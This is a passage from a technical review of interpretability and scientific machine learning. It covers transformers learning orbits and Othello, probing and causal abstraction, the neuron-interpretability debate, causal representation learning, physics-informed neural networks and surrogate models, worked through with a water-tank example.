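They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force itself. For our own solar system, they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest badly. In a larger test, they used 10,000 simulated systems and had the network predict only the strength of the force. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the strength of the force can't be worked out from the orbit alone. They therefore included the force at two moments from every test system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the distance to vary within a system. They then applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems.

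| Sample | Formula recovered for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in every sample, so the search could find it. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it built a different law for each sample. The evidence that the transformer lacks Newton's law seems stronger than the evidence that it built five other laws, because symbolic regression returns a formula even when the predictions follow no simple rule.

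Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such a network may instead retain only part of the board's state, enough to determine which moves are legal. They trained several networks on transcripts of games, and about 90 per cent of the networks' top predictions were legal moves. When they fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often produced an incorrect board that had exactly the same legal next moves as the true one. Under the inductive bias probe, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 for respecting the state and 0.62 for distinguishing states, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84.

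### Newton with a short window, Kepler with a long one

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause of the failure with orbits and found that three changes to the set-up made a large difference.

The first change concerned the bins. Two neighbouring bins are almost the same place, but each starts training as an unrelated list of random numbers, and the network has to learn from the data that they are close. Liu and colleagues examined the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had trained and found that these lists matched the true coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Points around a circular orbit turned into four blurred clusters. A network without a good map can't calculate distances reliably, let alone a force that depends on distance. In smaller experiments with D training tokens and V bins, the error in the map followed

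1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33)

so ten times as many bins would need about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. It is simpler to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

Vafa and colleagues had tried ordinary coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the coordinates' worse performance to accumulating errors. When the network generates an orbit, each predicted position becomes an input for the next, and small mistakes can grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary coordinates worked better than bins at every amount of training data they tried.

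These two changes still did not produce Newton's physics. The last change was to the context window, the number of past positions that the network can use. Newton's laws need only the two latest positions if the time step Δt is short:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

Here r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration, the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms alone would keep the planet moving in a straight line at a constant speed, and the third bends its path towards the sun. A network given only two positions has to calculate that bend somehow, but one given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and follow it to the next position.

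Liu and colleagues looked for both kinds of quantity inside the trained networks, using linear regression to predict each one from the neurons' values. The approximate R² values were:

| Quantity | Window of 2 positions | Window of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Size, shape and orientation of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The same kind of network therefore became more like Newton's model when given a short window of past positions, and more like Kepler's when given a long one. The long window also gave more accurate predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing between the networks by accuracy would have meant rejecting the one that represented the force.

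The two studies show that neither accuracy nor a large amount of data is enough to give a transformer the right mechanism, and that modest design choices can bring it much closer. But Liu and colleagues chose a window of two because they already knew that Newton's law involves acceleration, so they supplied part of the answer. Nobody would know which window to choose for an unknown system. Their task was also easier because it had a single planet and a star of fixed mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. They also did not repeat the inductive bias probe or the fine-tuning on forces, so it is unclear whether their short-window network would apply Newton's law to a new task.

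They speculate that it would do better in unfamiliar conditions, which is plausible. Suppose two networks forecast the level in a tank as it fills. One fits a curve to all the past readings, and the other uses only the latest two. If someone opens the tap further after ten minutes, the first network's forecasts will be off for some time because it is still fitting the old readings, while the second can recover as soon as it has two readings from after the change.

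### Looking inside a trained network

The regressions that Liu and colleagues used are called probes. A probe is a small model trained to read a variable from a network's activations, the values its neurons take for a given input. (The inductive bias probe has a similar name but tests behaviour.) A probe would recover the inflow exactly from network B, because the first neuron's activation minus half the second's equals p, even though no single neuron stands for the tap.

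A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Suppose network A had a third neuron that copied the volume, with a weight of zero in the output. A probe could read the volume perfectly from that neuron, but changing the neuron would not affect the output. Vafa and colleagues point out that when a probe could recover several descriptions of the state, its success cannot show which one the network uses.

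Other methods look for parts without starting from a known variable. A feature is a pattern across neurons that seems to stand for one concept. Researchers often look for features by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few items from a long list. A circuit is a group of connected neurons or features that carries out one step of a calculation.

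Causal abstraction adds a test by intervention. The researcher writes down a causal model of the calculation, matches its variables to parts of the network, and checks whether changing a part has the effect the causal model predicts. A common method is to swap activations between two inputs. For the tank, the causal model might be "calculate the leak, then subtract it from the inflow". We run each network once with an inflow of 2 and a volume of 20, and once with an inflow of 4 and a volume of 10. In the second run the leak is 1 litre a minute. If we transfer that leak to the first run, the causal model predicts a rate of 2 − 1 = 1.

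In network A, copying the second neuron's value from one run to the other gives 2 − 1 = 1, as predicted. In network B, the same swap gives 4 − 2 = 2, so that neuron does not correspond to the leak. Getting 1 in network B requires changing both neurons, to 3 and 2. Distributed alignment search, a more flexible version of the method, searches for combinations of neurons for which such swaps give the predicted result.

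Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, compared reading a state with changing it. They trained transformers on Othello, on variants with simpler rules, and on Rayworld, an invented world in which two discs move at constant speed and the network receives only a row of 128 brightness values. They used a linear probe to find which activations to change to flip an Othello piece or move a disc. Their Edit Index is +1 if the network's next prediction matches the edited world and −1 if it still matches the original one. They also trained an inverse map from the desired state directly to a set of activations.

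| Environment | Linear probe's score for reading the state | Edit Index using the probe | Edit Index using the inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Othello, simpler placement, no flipping | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Othello, standard placement, no flipping | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld | 0.872 | −0.10 | +0.59 |

The probe read the state most accurately in the game where editing failed most completely. Under those rules, every game fills the same checkerboard pattern, so each square has a fixed colour once filled. The network never needs to represent the colour separately from the square, so there is nothing for an edit to change. In Rayworld the inverse map worked, but apparently because it wrote a rough picture of the next frame into the network. Brodjian and colleagues found no sign that the network calculates with the discs' positions.

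They explain this using the causal state, the smallest summary of the past that still allows the best possible predictions. Training does not reward a network for keeping distinctions that this summary leaves out, even if the real system contains them. A harder prediction task can make the summary more detailed. In a version of Rayworld with eight rays, editing through the probe improved from +0.21 to +0.55 when Brodjian and colleagues showed each frame from a new viewpoint that the network could not know in advance. This fits the orbit results, where changing the information available to the network also changed what researchers could find inside it.

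### Whether an explanation is unique

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) cites findings that probes, sparse autoencoders, scores for the influence of each input, and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of neural networks whose weights are random. It argues that research on neural networks has the same problem as a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that appeared to track the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

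In Rayworld, for example, a nonlinear probe read the discs' state from an untrained network almost as well as from a trained one. The scores were within 0.03 of each other in all but one version. The inputs already contained the information, and the probe did most of the extraction. Anyone who reports a probe's score should therefore also report the score for an untrained network.

More than one explanation can pass that check. Network A's output, p − 0.1V, also equals 0.1(10p − V), so we could describe the network as subtracting the leak from the inflow, or as computing the level at which the tank will settle, 10p, and taking a tenth of the difference between that and the current level. The first neuron represents the inflow in the first account and a tenth of the final level in the second. Every swap of activations has the same result under both accounts. They differ only about the effect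 of widening the hole, which would lower the final level but not the inflow, and the network has no input for the size of the hole.

This is the identifiability problem again, with the network's internal workings as the data. Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives. That would show which of the listed explanations survives, but the list may omit a better one. The inductive bias probe has a similar limit, because the analyst must specify the state before testing for it.

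### The state of the field in late 2026

Researchers still disagree about which parts of a network to study. Many had given up on single neurons because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as a well-known one that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

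A neuron can push in a positive or a negative direction, and Cammarata counts each direction, or pole, separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. Much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that extend their job step by step during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on the activation threshold and on what counts as a single job.

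Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view by looking at what each neuron adds to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron helps a model produce the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. The neuron appears to have two unrelated functions when judged by the texts that activate it, but only one when judged by its effect on the output.

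A network can be hard to understand even when its individual neurons are readable. Goodfire's paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) replied that the paper's sparsity figures all came from one model, and measured 23 models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to keep predictions almost unchanged fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent related concepts. So even if a person can read each neuron, it remains hard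 to change one piece of the model's knowledge on its own.

Some large research groups have stopped treating a complete account of a network as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems (Smith et al., *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team published a similar statement, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team used to concentrate on breaking networks into interpretable components and describing how these interact, but now gives more weight to work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading their output. Another is that the company needs to investigate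 actual cases of unwanted behaviour.

A partial explanation of a neural network can be enough for some purposes, such as detecting harmful text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Such a monitor has to be reliable, but nobody needs to know how the rest of the network produces its answers.

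### Explaining the network and explaining the world

Safety researchers want to explain the network because they are concerned about its behaviour. A scientist who trains a network on a physical system usually wants to explain the system, and a correct account of the network may not help. If Liu and colleagues had traced every step in their long-window network, they would have learned how it fits ellipses. That would correctly explain its predictions without mentioning the force that holds the planets in orbit.

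In a more extreme case, the tank's operator keeps the level at 20 litres. A network trained on the tank's records could return 20 for every inflow, and it would then be perfectly transparent but have almost no scientific content.

Inspecting a network can still suggest something about the world, because researchers who find an unexpected variable inside an accurate model can then measure it. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a probe requires the researcher to know what to look for. They found the force because Newton had already described it. In a field without such a theory, someone would have to notice the new variable among thousands of activations and then test it with an experiment on the real system.

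### Learning the causal variables

Causal representation learning tries to avoid this search by training a network whose internal variables match the causes from the start. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, review the field. In its basic model, the data x, such as the pixels of an image, come from a few hidden variables z:

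x = f(z) + ε

z = Az + ν

The function f turns the hidden variables into data and may be very complicated, so researchers usually estimate it with a neural network. The matrix A describes how the hidden variables affect each other, and ε and ν are noise. Researchers aim to recover z, f and the causal graph from recordings of x.

Without further assumptions this is impossible, for the same reason that networks A and B are indistinguishable. Take any reversible transformation m of the hidden variables. Since

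f(z) = f(m⁻¹(m(z)))

a model with the hidden variables m(z) and a suitably adjusted f produces exactly the same data. Imagine a camera pointed at the two-tank system. One network might describe each picture by the two volumes, V and W, and another by their sum and difference. Both could redraw every picture perfectly.

Researchers have proved that various extra conditions remove this ambiguity. Some restrict f. For example, each hidden variable may need at least two "anchor" measurements that depend on it alone, such as two pixels that show only the upper tank. Others restrict the hidden variables, for instance by requiring them to form distinct clusters or change over time in particular ways. These can be enough to recover the variables but not, in general, the arrows between them.

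Most of the theorems that Moran and Aragam describe for the arrows rely on interventions. If someone scoops water out of the lower tank, W changes and V does not, whereas the sum and the difference both change. This is evidence against the sum and difference being the causal variables, but it does not rule out every alternative, because only one variable would also change in a network that used V and V + W. A "perfect" intervention, which cuts a variable off from all its usual causes, provides stronger evidence. If someone sets the lower tank's volume at random, W no longer depends on V, but V + W still does.

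Squires and co-authors proved in 2023 that recovering the graph can require at least one intervention on every hidden variable, even when f is linear. One perfect intervention on each is enough if f and the relations among the hidden variables are both linear. Buchholz and co-authors extended this result to nonlinear f when the hidden variables are normally distributed. Two further results don't assume linear relations, but they require at least two perfect interventions on each variable. The experimenter has to make these interventions on variables they can't see, perhaps without knowing how many there are.

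Differential equations can supply some of the missing constraints. In *Marrying Causal Representation Learning with Dynamical Systems for Science*, Yao, Muller and Locatello treat a system's fixed parameters as the hidden variables and its recorded path as the data. The parameters can be recovered fully if the form of the equation is known and different parameters always give different paths, but generally not if the form is unknown. In that case, pairs of recordings that share a parameter allow partial recovery. Given many pairs of filling curves, each pair from one tank with the tap at two settings, a network could learn to isolate the shared parameter k, though its output might be k² or 1/k rather than k itself. Yao and colleagues tested their approach on simulated wind and on records of sea-surface temperature, and said they knew of no earlier successful application of causal representation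 learning to real-world data.

The theorems identify variables but don't show what they represent. Most of the guarantees leave the order and scale of the variables open, and Moran and Aragam stress that a well-defined variable may still mean nothing to a reader. Interpreting a variable requires information from outside the model. In an application to gene activity, Zhang and co-authors used experiments that each switched on a known gene, and their network learned which hidden variable each experiment affected. A biologist could then work out what a variable stood for from the genes that changed it.

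## Networks that stand in for known equations: physics-informed networks and surrogates

Scientists often know the equation for a system and lack only a fast way to solve it. The tank equation has an exact solution, V = 20(1 − e^(−0.1t)) for a tank that starts empty. The equations for weather or turbulent fluids usually have no exact solution, and a simulator may need days to compute a single answer. To get answers faster, researchers can train a neural network on the equation itself, which is called a physics-informed network, or on the outputs of a simulator that has already solved it, which is called a surrogate. People can still read the equation in both cases, but they can't read how the network computes its answers.

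### The physics-informed loss

Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis introduced physics-informed networks in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)* (2017) and *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part II)* (2017), followed by a journal article, *Physics-informed neural networks*, in 2019. For the tank, such a network takes a time t and returns a volume, written V̂(t) to distinguish it from the true volume. Suppose there are N gauge readings V_i at times t_i. The modeller also picks M other times s_j, called collocation points, at which to test the equation. Training then minimises

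L = (1/N) Σ_i (V̂(t_i) − V_i)² + λ (1/M) Σ_j (dV̂/dt − p + kV̂)²

where the last bracket is evaluated at each s_j. The quantity inside it is the residual, which is zero wherever the network's curve obeys the tank equation. If the network returns 12 litres at some moment and its curve is rising by 1 litre a minute, the equation allows a rise of only 2 − 0.1 × 12 = 0.8. The residual is 0.2, and it adds 0.04 to the sum. The software calculates the slope exactly from the network's own formula, so this test needs no gauge reading. The weight λ has no natural value, because the first sum is in litres squared and the second is in litres per minute, squared.

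In the forward use, the modeller knows p and k and needs only one reading, the starting volume, for the network to solve the equation. In the inverse use, k is unknown, and training adjusts it along with the network's weights until the curve passes near the readings and satisfies the equation. The resulting k is still a calibrated parameter, so readings from a settled tank determine only p/k, as before.

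### What a reader can check

The residual gives a reader a test that ordinary networks lack. Anyone can pick a new moment, look up the network's volume and slope, and see whether they satisfy the equation. For the tank, this even limits how wrong the volume can be. Let e be the error V̂ − V and r the residual. Subtracting the true equation from the network's version gives

de/dt = −ke + r

The term −ke pulls the error back towards zero. If the network starts at the right volume and r stays within 0.02 litres a minute of zero, the error can never exceed 0.02/k, or 0.2 litres. With other equations, such as those of a chaotic system, a small residual early on can lead to a large error later.

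Even with the penalty, the network's insides are no easier to read, and no neuron has to represent the tap or the leak. A network trained with the tap at 2 litres a minute has no input for the tap, so to find out what happens at 3, the modeller has to change p in the loss and train again, or include p as an input from the start. The parts that someone can check and change separately are in the loss, outside the network.

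Although nobody can find k by looking at the weights, it can be recovered from the network's outputs. McShannon and Dietrich (2026), in *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, give a formula for any equation in which the unknown coefficient multiplies one term. For the tank it becomes

k̂ = Σ (p − dV̂/dt) V̂ / Σ V̂²

Suppose somebody typed k = 0.12 into the training program instead of 0.1. The network's curve would rise at 0.8 litres a minute at 10 litres and at 0.2 litres a minute at 15 litres. The formula applied to those two points gives k = (1.2 × 10 + 1.8 × 15)/(10² + 15²) = 39/325 = 0.12, which shows that the wrong value was entered.

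The training loss would not have exposed it, since the program measures the loss against whatever equation it was given. McShannon and Dietrich trained networks to simulate fluid in a box with a sliding lid, but gave them the wrong Reynolds number, which compares the fluid's inertia with its viscosity. Errors of 5 to 100 per cent in that number changed the flow by 26 to 71 per cent, but the loss stayed within the normal scatter between training runs. On Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves, their check for wrong coefficients raised a false alarm for 3 of 300 correctly trained networks and caught every network whose coefficient was off by 2 per cent or more. It failed on a harder equation when the wrong value was also built into the network's architecture. Even when it works, the check reveals only which k the modeller used. Finding out whether the real tank leaks at that rate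 still requires measuring the leak with a bucket and stopwatch.

### Low loss and a wrong answer

A physics-informed network can reach a very low loss and still be badly wrong. If the collocation points for the tank are five minutes apart, a curve could start at 0 litres with the correct slope of 2, rise to 20 litres before the next point, and stay there. A constant 20 litres also satisfies the equation, so the residual is zero at every collocation point. But the real tank holds only 7.9 litres after five minutes.

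Something similar happens with the convection equation,

∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

which moves a pattern u along at speed β without changing its shape. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, found that as β grows, the network loses the solution after a certain time. At a speed of 30, adjusting λ hardly helped. At a speed of 50, the network typically returns zero almost everywhere, as Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, illustrate. Zero satisfies the convection equation too, and only the starting pattern rules it out.

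Researchers disagree about the cause. One early explanation was that training gets trapped in a poor solution, separated from the right one by a barrier of higher loss. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, found no such barrier and concluded that training had stopped too early. To remedy this, they stored numbers with 64 bits instead of the usual 32, so that the program could register smaller improvements.

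Andersen and Matsubara blame overfitting, as in the tank example. They measured the loss at the collocation points and at 10,000 random points not used in training. In the failed convection run, the first loss fell steadily while the second stayed high, so the optimiser had worked, but only at the points it was given. They also showed that 64-bit numbers are not always enough. With the wave equation, a network using 64-bit numbers succeeded on a grid of 10,201 points but failed on one of 144.

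Their fix adds a penalty on the slope of the residual at each point, which makes it harder for the network to satisfy the equation at that point while violating it nearby. The table shows average relative errors with and without this penalty, using 64-bit numbers throughout.

| Equation | Error without penalty, about 10,400 points | Error with penalty | Points used with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
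| Convection | 0.0059 | 0.000005 | 800 |
| Reaction | 0.027 | 0.00001 | 456 |
| Wave | 0.0080 | 0.0004 | 444 |
| Allen–Cahn | 0.016 | 0.0001 | 4,396 |

Overfitting does not explain every case, however. On the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes boundaries between two phases of a material, both losses stayed high at 32-bit precision, and switching to 64-bit largely fixed the problem. Andersen and Matsubara call this an optimisation difficulty rather than a failure mode, which makes the claim in their title true partly by definition. Their comparison of the two losses is useful whichever explanation is right, because it does not require knowing the true solution.

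### Repairs and benchmarks in late 2026

Many earlier studies tested a repair while leaving the rest of the training procedure at basic default settings. In *PINNeval*, von Bargen, Ebrahimy and Römer (2026) say those results may not carry over to a better procedure. They combined repairs with strong choices for everything else and tested them on nine equations. In one comparison, they trained a large network with 32-bit numbers and a small one with 64-bit numbers, finishing the small network's training with a quasi-Newton method, which chooses each step using an estimate of how the loss curves.

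| Equation | Large network: relative error | Minutes | Small network: relative error | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.00026 | 49 | 0.00000001 | 7 |
| Wave | 0.000028 | 111 | 0.0000002 | 5 |
| Rayleigh–Taylor | 0.0088 | 514 | 0.0086 | 70 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 0.045 | 1,101 | 0.0073 | 70 |

The second-to-last equation describes a heavy fluid sinking through a lighter one, and the last describes a chaotic pattern like that of a flickering flame front. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the quasi-Newton stage, which requires 64-bit numbers. Using 64-bit numbers without that stage made no measurable difference. Andersen and Matsubara also used a quasi-Newton method, which may be why the extra precision helped them.

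Several of the more elaborate repairs place extra collocation points where the residual is large, but most of these did worse than drawing fresh random points. This fits the overfitting explanation, since a network can't easily memorise points that keep changing. Fixed weights for the loss terms were also reliable, and gave the lowest error on three of the nine equations.

Some problems are still hard for physics-informed networks. Morrow, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Shallow Networks for Physics-Informed Learning*, modelled sound at 475 kilohertz in molten metal, where the pressure oscillates rapidly from place to place. Five established designs typically failed, even with 64-bit numbers and a quasi-Newton method. A shallow network built from polynomials reduced the error to around 1 per cent. All the networks also trained on 136 pressure values from a conventional simulator,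 so they did not replace it completely.

Von Bargen and colleagues tested only forward problems, where physics-informed networks have the strongest competition because conventional solvers are often more accurate. Using the networks on inverse problems gives a scientist something more interesting, an estimate of a physical quantity, but these results are weaker evidence about how well the repairs recover parameters.

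### Building a surrogate

Training a surrogate requires runs of the simulator, but the trained surrogate can then estimate the output for a range of inputs. Suppose the tank simulator were very slow and we wanted the volume after ten minutes for any inflow between 1 and 3 litres a minute and any leak rate between 0.05 and 0.2 per minute.

1. Choose the inputs. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) mentions Latin hypercube sampling as a common method. For 20 runs, we cut each input's range into 20 slices and place the runs so that every slice contains exactly one. A full grid with the same spacing would take 400 runs.
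2. Run the simulator at each chosen pair of inputs and record the volume.
3. Fit a model that predicts the volume from p and k. Almost any machine-learning model will do.
4. Compare its predictions with simulator runs that played no part in the fitting.

A Gaussian process is a common choice when runs are scarce. *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching* (2026), a particle-physics paper, writes an emulator of this general type as

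g(x) = Σ β_i h_i(x) + u(x)

The sum is a simple trend, such as a straight line in each input, and u is a correction. A Gaussian process treats u as a random function whose values at nearby inputs are strongly correlated. Suppose our only run came out 0.5 litres above the trend, and the correlation between u at that input and u at a new one is 0.8. The best estimate of the correction at the new input is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 litres, and the uncertainty is √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 times what it would be without the run. Far from any run, the correlation drops to zero, so the prediction returns to the trend with the full uncertainty.

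*Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference* (2026) recommends emulators that report their own uncertainty, because a modeller can use it to decide where to run the simulator next and to carry the emulator's error into later calculations. But the reported uncertainty depends on assumptions, such as how quickly the correlation falls with distance.

A neural operator is better suited to inputs and outputs that are whole functions. For the tank, it could take the tap's setting over a day and return the day's volume curve. Two well-known types are the Deep Operator Network and the Fourier neural operator. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, note that these networks are typically accurate when the inputs lie within the range of the training data, and require far less computation than solving the equation. They add that a scientist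 also wants to know why the system behaves as it does, which these networks do not necessarily reveal.

The held-back runs in the last step test the surrogate only on the outputs someone chose to compare. *Parametric Matrix Models for Emulation in Nuclear and Many-Body Physics* (2026) warns that even an accurate emulator seldom respects conservation laws automatically. A surrogate that predicts the volumes of our two connected tanks separately could be close on both and still create or lose a little water. A modeller can test for this and report the size of any violation.

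Keeping one of the simulator's intermediate quantities may also help. *Surrogate Models for Linear Response* (2025) compared two emulators of how an atomic nucleus responds to an electric field, trained on up to 175 simulator runs and tested on 50 others. One emulator first reproduced the response at each frequency and then calculated the final number from it. The researchers attributed the difference in performance to this physical step, which also gives a reader one more quantity to compare with the simulator.

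### A borrowed explanation

If the tank surrogate returns 12.6 litres for p = 2 and k = 0.1, we can explain the number by going back to the simulator, which shows that the tap added 20 litres in ten minutes and 7.4 litres leaked out. The surrogate doesn't provide this explanation, and it may have calculated 12.6 quite differently. For surrogates whose purpose is speed, Gambhir and colleagues accept a black box as long as it reproduces the original model's predictions, since the original supplies most of the explanation.

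The simulator's explanation therefore applies to the surrogate only where someone has compared the two. At k = 0.4, outside the range of the training runs, the surrogate will still return a number, but the explanation in terms of taps and leaks may no longer apply to it. Gambhir and colleagues suggest testing a surrogate in limiting cases where the physics is simple. For a tank that starts empty, the volume should stay at zero with the tap shut, and after ten minutes with the hole sealed it should be ten times the inflow per minute. A surrogate that fails these tests may still be accurate in the middle of its range, but the user knows not to trust it near those limits.

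The simulator can also be wrong, and the surrogate reproduces its errors. If the real leak follows Torricelli's law but the simulator assumes a linear one, even a surrogate that matches the simulator exactly will predict the wrong flow, however clearly its predictions can be explained.

### Matching outputs and matching responses

Setting a simulator's input is already an intervention, because nothing inside the simulator determines the value. A surrogate fitted to well-spread runs can therefore predict the effect of do(p = 3) about as well as it predicts anything else. Its predictions are less reliable when the inputs varied together in the training runs, or when the intervention changes something that never varied across those runs.

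Weather and climate emulators often have the first problem, since many of them learn from historical records. Carbon dioxide and sea-surface temperature have risen together, so an emulator can attribute to one the warming caused by the other. In *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments*, Yao, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) held carbon dioxide at its 1940 level in one such emulator, ACE2, and let the oceans warm as they really did. Much of the warming near the surface disappeared, although the emulator had the warm oceans as an input.

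Their method, ReRoute, uses partial knowledge of the mechanism. It fixes the input in question, s, at a reference value s₀ inside the network G, and adds its effect back through a known formula Γ:

prediction = G(x, s₀, z) + Γ(s₀, s)

where x is the current state and z stands for the other inputs. They then train the network a little further on the original data.

The tank shows why this can work. Suppose a surrogate predicts the volume one minute ahead, and in all its training data the operator kept p = 20k. The step formula V + p − kV fits these data, but so does V + 20k − kV, in which the tap has no effect. Now suppose the inflow is fixed at 2 inside the network and p − 2 is added outside it, since each extra litre a minute adds about a litre in the next minute. To match the data, the network then has to learn V + 2 − kV, where k affects only the leak. The surrogate therefore predicts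 the correct volume when the tap is opened with k unchanged.

Yao and colleagues first tested ReRoute on a simulated substance that drifts and spreads, using training data in which the speeds of drift and spreading had a correlation of 0.989. For combinations of speeds far from the training data, a Fourier neural operator had an average error of 0.078 after 100 steps. ReRoute reduced this to 0.013 when it rerouted only the spreading and to 0.008 when it rerouted both. Because the known formula in this test was the exact solution of the equation for one step, the results show that the idea works but not that it saves anything over the simulator.

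The climate test was more demanding, because the formula covered only the immediate effect of carbon dioxide on radiation. ReRoute's error was 18 per cent lower than the original emulator's when carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled, and 32 per cent lower when carbon dioxide varied independently of ocean temperature. Under milder changes, the two had about the same error. ReRoute also restored much of the lost warming in the 1940 experiment, though no observation can confirm that result. The method assumes nearly exact knowledge of how the input enters the system, so it suits radiation better than a drug with an uncertain target.

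### Surrogates trained on interventions

The remaining problem is an intervention that the training runs never included. Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators*, studied it with a simulated epidemic. An agent-based simulator follows individuals, and theirs placed each person in a cell of a square grid. A susceptible person with n infected neighbours catches the disease in the next step with probability

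1 − (1 − α)^n

so with α = 0.2 and two infected neighbours the chance is 36 per cent. Infected people recover at random, and recovered people eventually become susceptible again. A lockdown sets α to zero for a few steps.

The surrogates predicted only how many people were susceptible, infected or recovered at each step. Dyer and colleagues compared two ways to get those totals. One is to impose a lockdown in the simulator and count the people afterwards. The other is to translate the lockdown into a change to the surrogate and run the surrogate. A surrogate is interventionally consistent if both methods give the same distribution of results. Perfect agreement usually can't be achieved, so they minimised the average mismatch over a chosen set of interventions, and trained a small network to translate the simulator's rates into the surrogate's.

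They built three surrogates. The first was the standard epidemic equation, which has terms for infection, recovery and loss of immunity. The second was a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step. The third passed the equation's output through a recurrent network. They trained each surrogate twice, once on runs that included lockdowns and once on runs without them. The table gives mean squared errors on a common scale.

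| Surrogate | Trained with lockdowns, tested on a mixture | Trained without, tested on a mixture | Trained with lockdowns, tested without | Trained without, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic equation | 8.2 | 22.4 | 18.4 | 4.4 |
| Equation plus network | 3.4 | 18.5 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Network alone | 3.5 | 49.4 | 4.1 | 2.9 |

The surrogate that combined an equation with a network and was trained without lockdowns had the lowest error on ordinary runs, 2.5, so anyone testing only on those runs would have chosen it. In one example, however, it predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections, although the lockdown sharply reduced them in the simulator. Training on lockdowns corrected this and raised the error on ordinary runs only to 3.6.

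Including an equation also reduced the error when there were no lockdowns in training. The network alone had an error of 49.4 on the mixture, more than twice that of either surrogate with an equation. But the equation did not fully make up for the missing lockdowns, probably because it assumes everyone mixes with everyone else, while people on the grid infect only their neighbours. Rates adjusted to compensate for that difference in ordinary runs may no longer do so when infection stops.

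This was one small simulator with one kind of policy, and even the "observational" training runs had randomly chosen infection rates and starting conditions, as Dyer and colleagues point out. The average mismatch can be low even when the error for a particular intervention is large. A surrogate that tracks only a total, such as the combined volume of two tanks, cannot be consistent if the effect depends on which part someone changes.

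An ordinary surrogate is usually enough for calibration or sensitivity analysis, where a modeller varies the same inputs thousands of times within a tested range. Keeping some of the simulator's causal structure is worth the extra work when people will use the surrogate to compare policies, they know roughly which policies those will be, and the simulator is too slow to run for each one. The training runs also need to include those policies, because the epidemic equation alone did not prevent the lockdown error. If the simulator is only moderately slow, an easier option is to use the surrogate to find a few promising policies and then run those in the simulator itself.

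## Models that are part equation and part network

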